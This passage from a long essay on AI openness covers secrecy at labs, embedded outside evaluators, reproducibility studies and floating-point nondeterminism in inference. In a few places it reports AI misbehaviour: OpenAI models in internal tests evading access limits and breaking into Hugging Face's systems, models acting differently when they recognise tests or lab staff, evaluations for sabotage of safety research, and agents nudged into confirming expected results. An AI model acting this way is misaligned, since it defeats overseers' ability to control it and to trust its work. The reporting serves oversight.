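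Delaying publication of a valuable method by six months is a fairly modest form of secrecy. Google gets time to use the method first, and other researchers get it eventually. But according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company also held back results in which Google's own models did worse than others, and studies of weaknesses in OpenAI's models. There can be a security reason to delay a paper about a rival's weakness until the rival has fixed it. But publishing a low score for a Google model wouldn't help attackers or teach competitors a method. The most likely reason for hiding it is embarrassment, and the loss to science is serious, because readers of the published papers will think Google's models are better than they are.

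Secrecy may also hurt the company. The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that DeepMind's publication rules would stifle progress, presumably including progress that Google would have used. In August 2026 Nolan reported that DeepMind was losing its appeal to researchers. In early 2023 it hired about twelve for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

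The rules were probably not the main cause of the departures. Many of those who left went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also keep their methods secret, and a researcher who wanted above all to publish would have had little reason to choose either company. Staff told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, and pressure to build products. If anything, the departures suggest that researchers will accept secrecy when the pay is good enough.

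### Disclosures that give little away

The arguments for withholding apply much more strongly to some material than to other material:

| Material | What an attacker could gain | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's abilities without the safeguards | A finished model without the cost of training |
| Training recipe | Little, without thousands of processors | Methods that may have taken years to develop |
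| Details of safety filters | A way to practise evading them unnoticed | Some help in building its own filters |
| Evaluation methods | Little, unless the tests contain dangerous instructions | Better ways to test its own models |
| Incident reports | Clues to attacks that still work | A warning about mistakes to avoid |

A company that publishes its evaluation methods tells outsiders how it prompted the model, how many attempts it allowed and how it scored the answers. None of this reveals how to build the model. Companies do have good reasons to keep some test questions private. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and future models may memorize published questions. Companies could still publish the procedure, a few harmless examples and the full results, including the failures.

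If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company's website, an incident report gives rivals almost no help in training a better agent. The report might help an attacker until the company has fixed the fault, but delaying publication briefly would address that risk. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. The main harm to the company is to its reputation, because the report shows what its agent did, but that is also why the public needs the report.

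The hard cases are facts that matter to both safety and competition. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies, who said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's question about whether a model reasons in readable text is a good example, because a faster but unreadable form of reasoning would be a valuable secret, and people monitoring the model would urgently need to know about it.

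## The case for inspection by vetted outsiders

An evaluator who has agreed to protect a company's secrets could check whether its new model reasons in readable text and tell the public the result without describing the design. This is a compromise between publishing everything and trusting the company.

### From controlled use to inspection

The compromise began as a proposal about ordinary users. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which a developer keeps its model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface the developer controls. Shevlane pointed out that people can use a model as a tool without having a copy of it, whereas earlier debates had mostly treated a model as information that a developer could either publish or keep. A hospital could have the model summarise patients' notes, for example, while the developer blocked requests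 for help with weapons.

By early 2024 some companies had invited outsiders to test their best models, but as far as the public knew, these testers could do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more access. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so they have to guess where the failures are. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

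While lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, but queries do have an advantage over documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that queries show how a system behaves in practice, and treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have. An inspector who only read a system's design documents could approve it even though it fails in use.

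### What each level of access can establish

An inspector with black-box access, meaning they can only query the model, can refute a company's claim that its chatbot won't write exploits by getting it to write one. Rare failures are harder to find this way. Suppose a model agrees to a dangerous request 0.5% of the time. An inspector who sends the request 100 times and reads only the text has about a 61% chance of never seeing the model agree, yet a service that received the request a million times would comply about 5,000 times. If the company also reveals the probability of each possible next token, the inspector may see on the first attempt that the model had a small chance of starting with "Sure" instead of "Sorry".

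Some companies also let inspectors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may show whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did.

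A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its behaviour, so reading it is not enough. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. Its head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

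An inspector with the weights can find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. A model trained to stop writing exploits may look harmless in both its answers and its reasoning. The inspector can finetune it on a few exploits and see how quickly the ability returns. Since finetuning can also teach something new, the inspector should finetune a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If only the company's model becomes good at exploits, it probably had the ability all along, and someone who stole the weights could restore it just as easily. The weights also let an inspector calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, instead of trying wordings one by one.

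Inspectors don't need their own copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run whatever tests they like on it but cannot copy its weights.

As with Moonshot's model, outsiders can learn little about the company's practices from the weights. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published four claims that it thinks every developer must be able to make. One is that no model working inside the company has ever tried to undermine its own safety controls or those of its successors. Checking this claim requires records of the model's work inside the company and staff who can explain them. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, suggested that evaluators could also compare checkpoints to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared, according to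 Сизов's *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

Records of ordinary work also help inspectors assess models that can detect when they are being tested. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt was not convinced, because such samples reveal a problem only after it has happened. An inspector would therefore want both the records and the freedom to devise new tests.

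Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had. Finding no dangerous ability in a model is much weaker evidence that it has none after a week of sending prompts than after a week of finetuning.

### Accountability without publication

Few investors expect to read a company's ledgers to check that its profits are real. An auditor reads them and publishes an opinion, without revealing to rivals what the company pays its suppliers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise measure the nuclear material at a site to check whether any is missing, without publishing the plant's design. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists on-site inspections in banking, meat production and drug manufacturing as further precedents.

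Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own programme in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says that some of the information behind its safety decisions would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will examine it and publish their evidence and conclusions. If this works, the public gets an independent judgement of the model without the weights or training method reaching criminals or competitors.

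An evaluator working on a company's premises is likely to come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. But the company can also use physical security there, which it can't do when it sends material to an outsider's office. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take with them, and agreeing on a waiting period, presumably before they could work for a rival.

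Embedded evaluators can also examine a model long before its release. In 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators might not have prevented it, but they could have tested the restrictions beforehand. A METR staff member had already done something similar at Anthropic in March, spending three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents.

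The comparison with other industries has limits. Accountants follow agreed rules and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Even with a clear standard, inspectors can miss what they aren't allowed to see. After the Gulf War of 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq, whose declared sites they had visited regularly, had been running a secret weapons programme. An AI company could also pass an honest inspection if it chose what the inspectors saw, so the value of the compromise depends on the terms of the inspection.

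### The proposals of September 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued for compulsory third-party testing. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block a release based on the results. Anthropic also proposed that developers be required to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reported that the proposal included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that a company could not pick the most lenient one.

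In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. He wanted AI companies to slow down, and someone had to verify that they kept to the limits they agreed. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

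OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the commitment was "a great idea" and promised that his company would do the same, with details to follow (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations thought such promises should include. The group included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and other organisations that do such evaluations and so have an interest in the terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which followed on 30 September, proposed that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports.

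All of them wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, though employees differ in what they can see. Krywko reports that Amodei offered access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter asked for access to the same systems, data and offices as senior staff doing comparable work, along with candid private conversations with employees. The private conversations matter because an engineer may not mention a problem while a manager is listening. Altman's reply did not define employee access, and according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the resulting pilot appeared much more restrictive than his pledge.

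Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum letter goes further and demands full editorial control for evaluators, who would decide what their reports conclude. It would also have them disclose how much access they had, how they worked and where they disagreed with each other or with the company's staff. Its signatories wanted this in addition to greater public openness and wider access for other researchers, who can't repeat a confidential test.

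The signatories would forbid evaluators from accepting any reward that depends on their findings and from having any other significant business with the company. Apollo Research had adopted a similar rule the year before. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges its clients a fair market price, which never depends on the outcome, and accepts no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates.

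An evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the next contract. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about 25 million dollars for auditing the energy company Enron and about 27 million for other services. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. The letter's ban on other business would rule out payments for other services, but the evaluator would still depend on its fee. Its signatories therefore also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic's earlier idea of assigning evaluators would also help, but under its voluntary programme Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

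Redaction caused the sharpest disagreement. According to Krywko, Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that begins by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected political and commercial considerations to determine what the company removed, whatever the technical rule was.

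Chiodo's position is too strict, since even the letter's signatories would let a company protect intellectual property, security and privacy, though they would limit the time it has to do so. But Edwards is right that these categories are open to dispute, because an embarrassing fact about training can easily be proprietary too. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful safeguard. The evaluator would state whether the withheld material affects the report's conclusions, so readers would know when to be suspicious without seeing the material itself.

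### Self-regulation, capture and staff

Some critics objected to leaving the arrangement to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amodei had called on governments to require the same of other companies. Until governments do, a company that dislikes a report can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

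Chiodo also thought Amodei naive about what inspectors need. A million documents, he told Krywko, are as useless to an auditor as none, and "these auditors need access to people, primarily". An engineer can explain in five minutes which of 400 dashboards anyone looks at. But Edwards called giving auditors a desk at the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worried that auditors who work beside the engineers and go to the Friday drinks would make friends there and find it harder to criticise them.

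Easing one of these worries can worsen the other, because the conversations that inform an inspector can also make the inspector sympathetic to the company. Companies could replace evaluators regularly, much as American law requires the partner who leads a company's audit to step down after five years. They could also bring in several organisations, as requested in the AI Evaluator Forum letter, so that one team might notice what another has stopped questioning.

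Both remedies take more people, and qualified people are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work properly. The teams so far have been much smaller. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month placement of six people at OpenAI. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI over six days, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe such agents as often unreliable.

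## How often published AI results survive a repeat

Few people see an AI company's internal tests. Published research should be much easier to check, because researchers describe what they did and often share their code. Angermeir and colleagues tested this most directly, by trying to rerun studies from two 2024 software engineering conferences.

### Rerunning studies of commercial models

The team began with 85 papers reporting experiments with language models on tasks such as translating code between programming languages. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team ran four of these experiments 30 times each. The fifth cost about $30 per run, so they stopped after 15.

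They then checked whether each published score fell inside the 95% range of the reruns, which they estimated by giving the observed scores random weights, working out the range, repeating the process 10,000 times and averaging the results. By this standard they could not fully reproduce any of the five studies. They partly reproduced two. Here is one value from each:

| Task and measure | Published value | 95% range of reruns | The study as a whole |
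|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs into other languages (% successful) | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising PHP code (quality score) | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns (% equivalent to the correct one) | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 | Not reproduced; 5 of 26 values in range |
| Detecting security flaws in code (% of warnings that were right) | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 | Partly reproduced; about two thirds of values in range |
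| Sorting computer log messages (similarity score) | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 | Partly reproduced; 25 of 32 values in range |

This test is stricter for stable results than for noisy ones. The log-sorting score failed although it missed the range by only 0.015, while the security study would have passed with any figure from about 53% to 81%.

The test also compares numbers rather than conclusions. In the study of search patterns, most values fell outside the range but the trends were the same. This is only partly reassuring, because one of the trends, that a model succeeds more often in ten attempts than in one, was almost certain to recur. In the summarising study, the conclusion failed along with the numbers. The study had proposed a new way of writing prompts, but in the reruns the new prompts were slightly better than the old ones for Java and worse for Python and PHP.

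Five studies are too few to estimate a reproducibility rate. Even if 45% of such studies were fully reproducible, all five in a random sample would fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The stronger finding is that 64 of the 69 papers never reached testing.

### Missing files, changed models and chance

Most of the 85 papers could not be repeated because material was missing. Thirty-five did not provide their code or data, and another 15 left out so much that nobody could fill the gaps. Eight identified their model only as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Among the 18 papers that looked complete, six lacked files that the programs needed, and six had trouble with the versions of other software they relied on. The team did not ask the original researchers for help because it wanted an independent test, but a few emails might have made some of these papers repeatable.

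OpenAI's changes to its models affected fewer papers, but emailing the researchers could not have solved the problem. Five of the 18 papers relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Most of the experiments in the summarising study used a version of Codex, so the team could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5. The translation and security studies did not record which model version they used, so the team had to choose one.

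The largest gap, which chance does not explain, was in the translation study. It reported an average success rate of 79.9%, but the best of the 15 reruns reached 56%. The original researchers may have used a different version of GPT-4 or a setting they did not report, or they may have made a mistake, but the reruns do not show which.

Chance matters much more in the security study. With the same model and prompts, the share of correct warnings in one configuration ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs. The original researchers had run their experiments twice to allow for such variation, but two runs were too few to reveal how large it was.

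### Badges for working code

Angermeir and colleagues found that reviewers had given 16 of the papers the ACM's badge for reusable artefacts. A year after the conferences, the artefacts for eight of those papers did not meet the badge's conditions. Four were incomplete, three did not work and one had poor instructions. Most of the files had not changed since 2024, so either the reviewers had missed the faults or software that the code relied on had changed.

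Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, found a similar problem in a much larger sample of 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They searched the accompanying files for what they call reproducibility smells, such as a dead link, a missing script or an unrecorded software version. Practice had improved modestly in recent years. Badges awarded to papers often showed that the files existed, but did not guarantee that the code would run properly or keep running. Because the team looked for faults by reading the files and instructions, its review can show that a paper lacks something a rerun would need, but not how many of the complete papers would give their published numbers if rerun.

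AI papers were often poorly documented even before language models. Snelleman and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences, which assessed how well each paper documented its method, data and experiments. None of the 325 papers the survey applied to counted as fully reproducible, although later papers did better than earlier ones.

### Results that reproduce and are still wrong

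A rerun will repeat any data leakage in the original study. Data leakage is a common mistake in machine learning in which a model trains on information it would not have in real use, and so scores higher on the test than it should.

Suppose a hospital has 500 scans, two from each of 250 patients, and wants a model that recognises a disease. The researchers pick 400 scans at random for training and keep 100 for the test. About 80 of the test scans will then belong to patients whose other scan was in the training set. If the model has learned to recognise those patients, it can get all 80 right without detecting any sign of the disease. If it gets 12 of the remaining 20 right, its score is 92%, but on new patients it would be 60%. Anyone who reruns the code will get 92% again. Putting both scans from each patient on the same side of the split prevents this error.

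In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields that use machine learning. The count includes only cases that somebody had already caught, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is. They also examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had seemed to outperform logistic regression, an old statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better. They could find the errors because the original researchers had shared their code and data, which is a good reason to share them even when a rerun gives exactly the published result.

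A result can also mislead because the researchers ran too few tests. In 2025 Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small reasoning models whose developers had reported gains in mathematics. They used the same settings for every model and repeated each test with different random seeds. One popular test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores on it varied between seeds by more than many of the reported gains. Most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than reported, while those from finetuning on worked solutions held up better.

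Noise of this size matters when rival methods are a few points apart, but it cannot explain the overall progress of reasoning models, which have gone from failing most such questions to answering nearly all of them.

### A comparison with the social sciences

Research outside AI also loses its data and code. The SCORE project, in which 865 researchers took part, tested published work across the social sciences, according to Weech (2026) in *Research-grade AI*. Its results on reproduction appeared in April 2026 in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. The researchers sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018, obtained data for 182 and assessed 143. They reproduced the published statistics exactly for 53.6% of the 143 and came at least close for 73.5%. For effect sizes, "close" meant within 15% of the published figure.

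These percentages cover only the papers that the researchers could try to reproduce. The original authors had made their data available for 144 of the 600 papers, or 24%. The 105 papers whose results were at least approximately reproduced are 17.5% of the whole sample, and nobody knows how many of the papers without data would have reproduced. If researchers who share data tend to be more careful, the rate for all 600 papers is below 73.5%.

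The accepted manuscript, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, has slightly different totals and reports higher success rates when more material was shared. When the analysts had both data and code, they at least approximately reproduced 88% of papers. When they had the data but had to write their own code, they did so for 73%. When they also had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources, they did so for 38%. Some of the failures in the last group are probably due to wrong guesses by the analysts rather than errors in the papers.

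Availability looks about the same in the two fields. Angermeir and colleagues judged 18 of 69 papers (26%) to be complete at first sight, even though they had chosen some of the papers for their badges. A social scientist who has the data and code can usually repeat the analysis, since a survey from 2012 still contains the same answers. But a software engineer with equally complete files may find that the model is no longer available.

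In the social sciences too, code that runs can contain errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports a check of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about 25% of the studies contained coding errors, not counting minor faults such as a missing package. All the journals enforced data-sharing rules, and Brodeur (2026) warns that the sample may give an optimistic upper bound.

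SCORE also tested claims with new evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that for 151 of 274 claims, or 55%, the new study found a statistically significant result in the same pattern. The typical new study had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported, so chance misses due to small samples can't account for many of the failures. Reproduction is thus the easier test, and a paper that passes it may still report an effect that doesn't exist.

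### Whether AI makes checking cheap

Checking published results by hand is slow, and few researchers build a career on it. Weech hopes for a tool that would automatically verify a paper's results from its code and data. AI agents can already do much of this.

In CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, an agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run and answers questions about the output. The best agent at launch got 21% of the hardest tasks right. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had reached about 95% after a manual review corrected grading mistakes, and Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, declared the benchmark solved. OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, is harder because the agent has to write the code for a machine-learning paper itself. The best agent at the time scored 21%, while doctoral students scored 41% on a few of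 the papers. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are only a starting point.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's current coding agent both reproduced a large share of the findings they were given, with Claude Code well ahead. But giving the agents the original paper biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible, presumably because they could see which number to aim for. Subtle changes in the prompt could also lead them to search for an analysis that confirmed the expected result, so someone who wants a paper to pass could get a favourable check without telling the agent to cheat.

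When a language model reanalyzed published studies in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), its estimate came within 0.05 of the published effect for 24% of studies and within 0.20 for 50%. Effects were measured as the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so an estimate within 0.20 of the published one could still miss a small effect completely.

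Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. Some failures to reproduce the results came from the agents' errors. Others arose because the paper didn't fully specify the analysis, so a human reader would also have had to guess.

### What 3,460 flagged papers mean

The largest check so far covers economics. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of published code and data from five leading journals. The workflow repeats the original calculations and compares the results with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%.

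A flag means that the workflow found at least one mismatch in an article or its online appendix, so the 78% figure does not show that 78% of economics is wrong. An economics paper can contain hundreds of numbers, and a mismatch could come from a typing error in an appendix table, a newer version of a statistics program or a mistake by the AI. The check of 110 papers counted individual results rather than whole articles, which helps explain how more than 85% of the results could pass. Schwartz and colleagues say that their workflow is not meant to evaluate articles and that the work is still in progress, especially on the appendices.

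Their other main finding is that in 963 of the 1,908 articles the workflow checked, removing a single unit of data, such as one person or one country, would change a reported estimate by more than 100%. This too may be less serious than it sounds. One such estimate is enough to include an article, and an estimate of 0.01 that becomes 0.03 has changed by 200%, although both figures may mean "almost no effect". But if a paper's main conclusion rests on such an estimate, readers should know that it depends on a single unit of data, which an exact rerun would not reveal.

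*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives an idea of how many mismatches come from the AI's errors. Its agents rebuilt the analyses of just over 300 finance papers, and other agents audited their work. The first audit found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 of the rebuilt analyses, which the agents had to fix before continuing. For 271 papers, the rebuilt estimate still differed from the published one by more than 10% and by more than rounding could explain. An auditing agent found significant errors in 24 of these analyses, and 14 passed once the agents had fixed them. Many of the other mismatches may have arisen because the rebuilt data differed from the original. For 115 papers, the agents never fully matched the sample to the paper's rules.

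Publishing such mismatches before an expert has looked at them can be unfair to the researchers. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers but checked only 659 in depth. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who works with Durrett, looked at a few of the alleged errors. One concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement generous but supported by evidence, although he had co-written a paper criticising it. A few cases can't show what share of the 872 is mistaken, but they do show that a person should have checked the findings before the post called them errors.

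AI checkers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors these checkers find in economics papers that evaluate policies. The best models found about 30% in early 2025, and in July 2026 one found 99% when each paper contained a single error. The price of finding half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year. Checkers still miss more when a paper has several errors, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to which findings need human review.

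A checker should raise few false alarms as well as find nearly every error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, and a checker catches 99 of them but also flags 10% of the 900 sound ones. It will raise 189 flags, 90 of them false, and someone who understands the subject will have to go through them all.

The work of checking papers will grow, because AI also writes them. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes *The Economist* on a check of 1,000 economics papers that Yanagizawa-Drott's project generated with AI. The check found at least one severe error in 842 of them. The verification firm Refine used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers that the top economics journals had accepted in 2026. It flagged 4,158 issues but found a grave error in only one paper in ten.

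Easy checking also requires access to the original materials. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes an AI-assisted workflow for reproducing political science studies. Of the 384 studies sampled, 251 had accessible code and data, and the workflow fully reproduced 237 of those (94%). Missing code or data was therefore a much bigger obstacle than faulty code or data. A similar agent could probably have repaired much of the broken code that Angermeir and colleagues found, but it could not have rerun the experiments on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

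## Whether training and inference can be repeated exactly

Even if a company never changes a model, the same request can get different answers. One cause is random sampling, which a user can switch off by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The answers may still differ because of the way computers add numbers. Engineers can now prevent this, though with drawbacks that depend mainly on how many kinds of machine must produce the same answer.

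### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. Horace He gives an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). A format with three significant digits can hold 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but their sum, 1,253.4, needs five, so the computer rounds it to 1,250.

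The amount lost to rounding depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the numbers that the standard 64-bit format can hold near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the two huge numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should add up to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

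A language model's calculations consist largely of sums, many with thousands of terms. These calculations usually run on graphics processors, chips with many cores that work at the same time. Several cores can each add part of one sum, and the chip then combines the subtotals. If the software divides the sum differently next time, the last digits of the result may change.

### How other users can change an answer

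Thinking Machines Lab showed that when a model answers a question, the order in which a graphics processor's cores finish doesn't affect the order in which the usual software combines their results. Many engineers had thought it did. A graphics processor that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits every time.

The real cause is how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but some cores would be idle when it is small, so the software splits each sum among several cores. For example, one core might add 100 numbers from first to last on a busy server, while on a quiet one five cores might add 20 each and then combine their subtotals. The rounding therefore happens in different places even though the user has sent the same request.

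Small numerical errors usually don't change a model's answer noticeably. If one token has a probability of 95% and the next most likely has 3%, an error in the last digits won't change which one the software picks, but it can if two tokens are almost tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these errors in four models and found that they were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but much smaller near 0 or 1. Longer answers also have more chances for a near tie. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two answers can become very different.

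Thinking Machines Lab tested how often identical requests produce different answers by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The temperature was zero and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

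The company then rewrote the operations so that each sum was done in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one graphics processor. Producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version, which was about 60% longer than usual. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 20% performance loss from the same post, but that figure covers only matrix multiplication.

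Even with batch invariance, a model can give different answers on different numbers of processors, because each processor adds up its own share of a sum and the subtotals depend on how the sum is divided. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics questions in twelve set-ups, combining one, two, four or eight processors with three batch sizes. With the usual software, the twelve set-ups gave twelve different answers to each question. With batch invariance alone, they gave an average of 7.87 different answers. The team then made the processors add numbers in a fixed pattern of pairs that stays the same however many processors share the work, and every set-up gave the same answer. This took 22% to 63% longer than the usual software, and batch invariance accounted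 for 10 to 33 percentage points of the increase.

Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the number of processors moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these questions by over 4%, and they cite earlier work that found variation of up to 9% across set-ups. Someone who compares two models on different computers could therefore mistake a difference caused by rounding for a difference in ability. Exact repetition removes this error, but researchers still need to vary the conditions to learn how much a score depends on luck.

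### Why developers want identical results

Developers have a commercial reason to make training and inference exactly repeatable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. Both calculate the probability of every token, and the training method relies on their results matching. The results usually differ because the two programs split up the arithmetic differently.

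Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, trained a model with about 30 billion weights for 300 steps. With ordinary software, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. When the two programs produced identical probabilities, accuracy kept improving and ended at 36.7%. The team ran each version only once, so other runs might collapse later or not at all. However, the mismatch between the programs began to rise before the scores fell, which fits the explanation that it caused the collapse.

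Earlier systems solved this by making both programs follow the same order, which can reduce training throughput by up to 91%, according to Zhu and colleagues' measurements. Their own system, UniMatch, either keeps each sum on one processor or converts the subtotals to integers before adding them. Integers give the same total in any order, as long as there is room for all their digits, so each program can keep its fastest settings. A training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as usual. However, the guarantee covers only the probabilities. Part of the calculation that changes the weights still depends on how the processors divide the work, so two UniMatch runs could produce different models.

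### Repeating a training run

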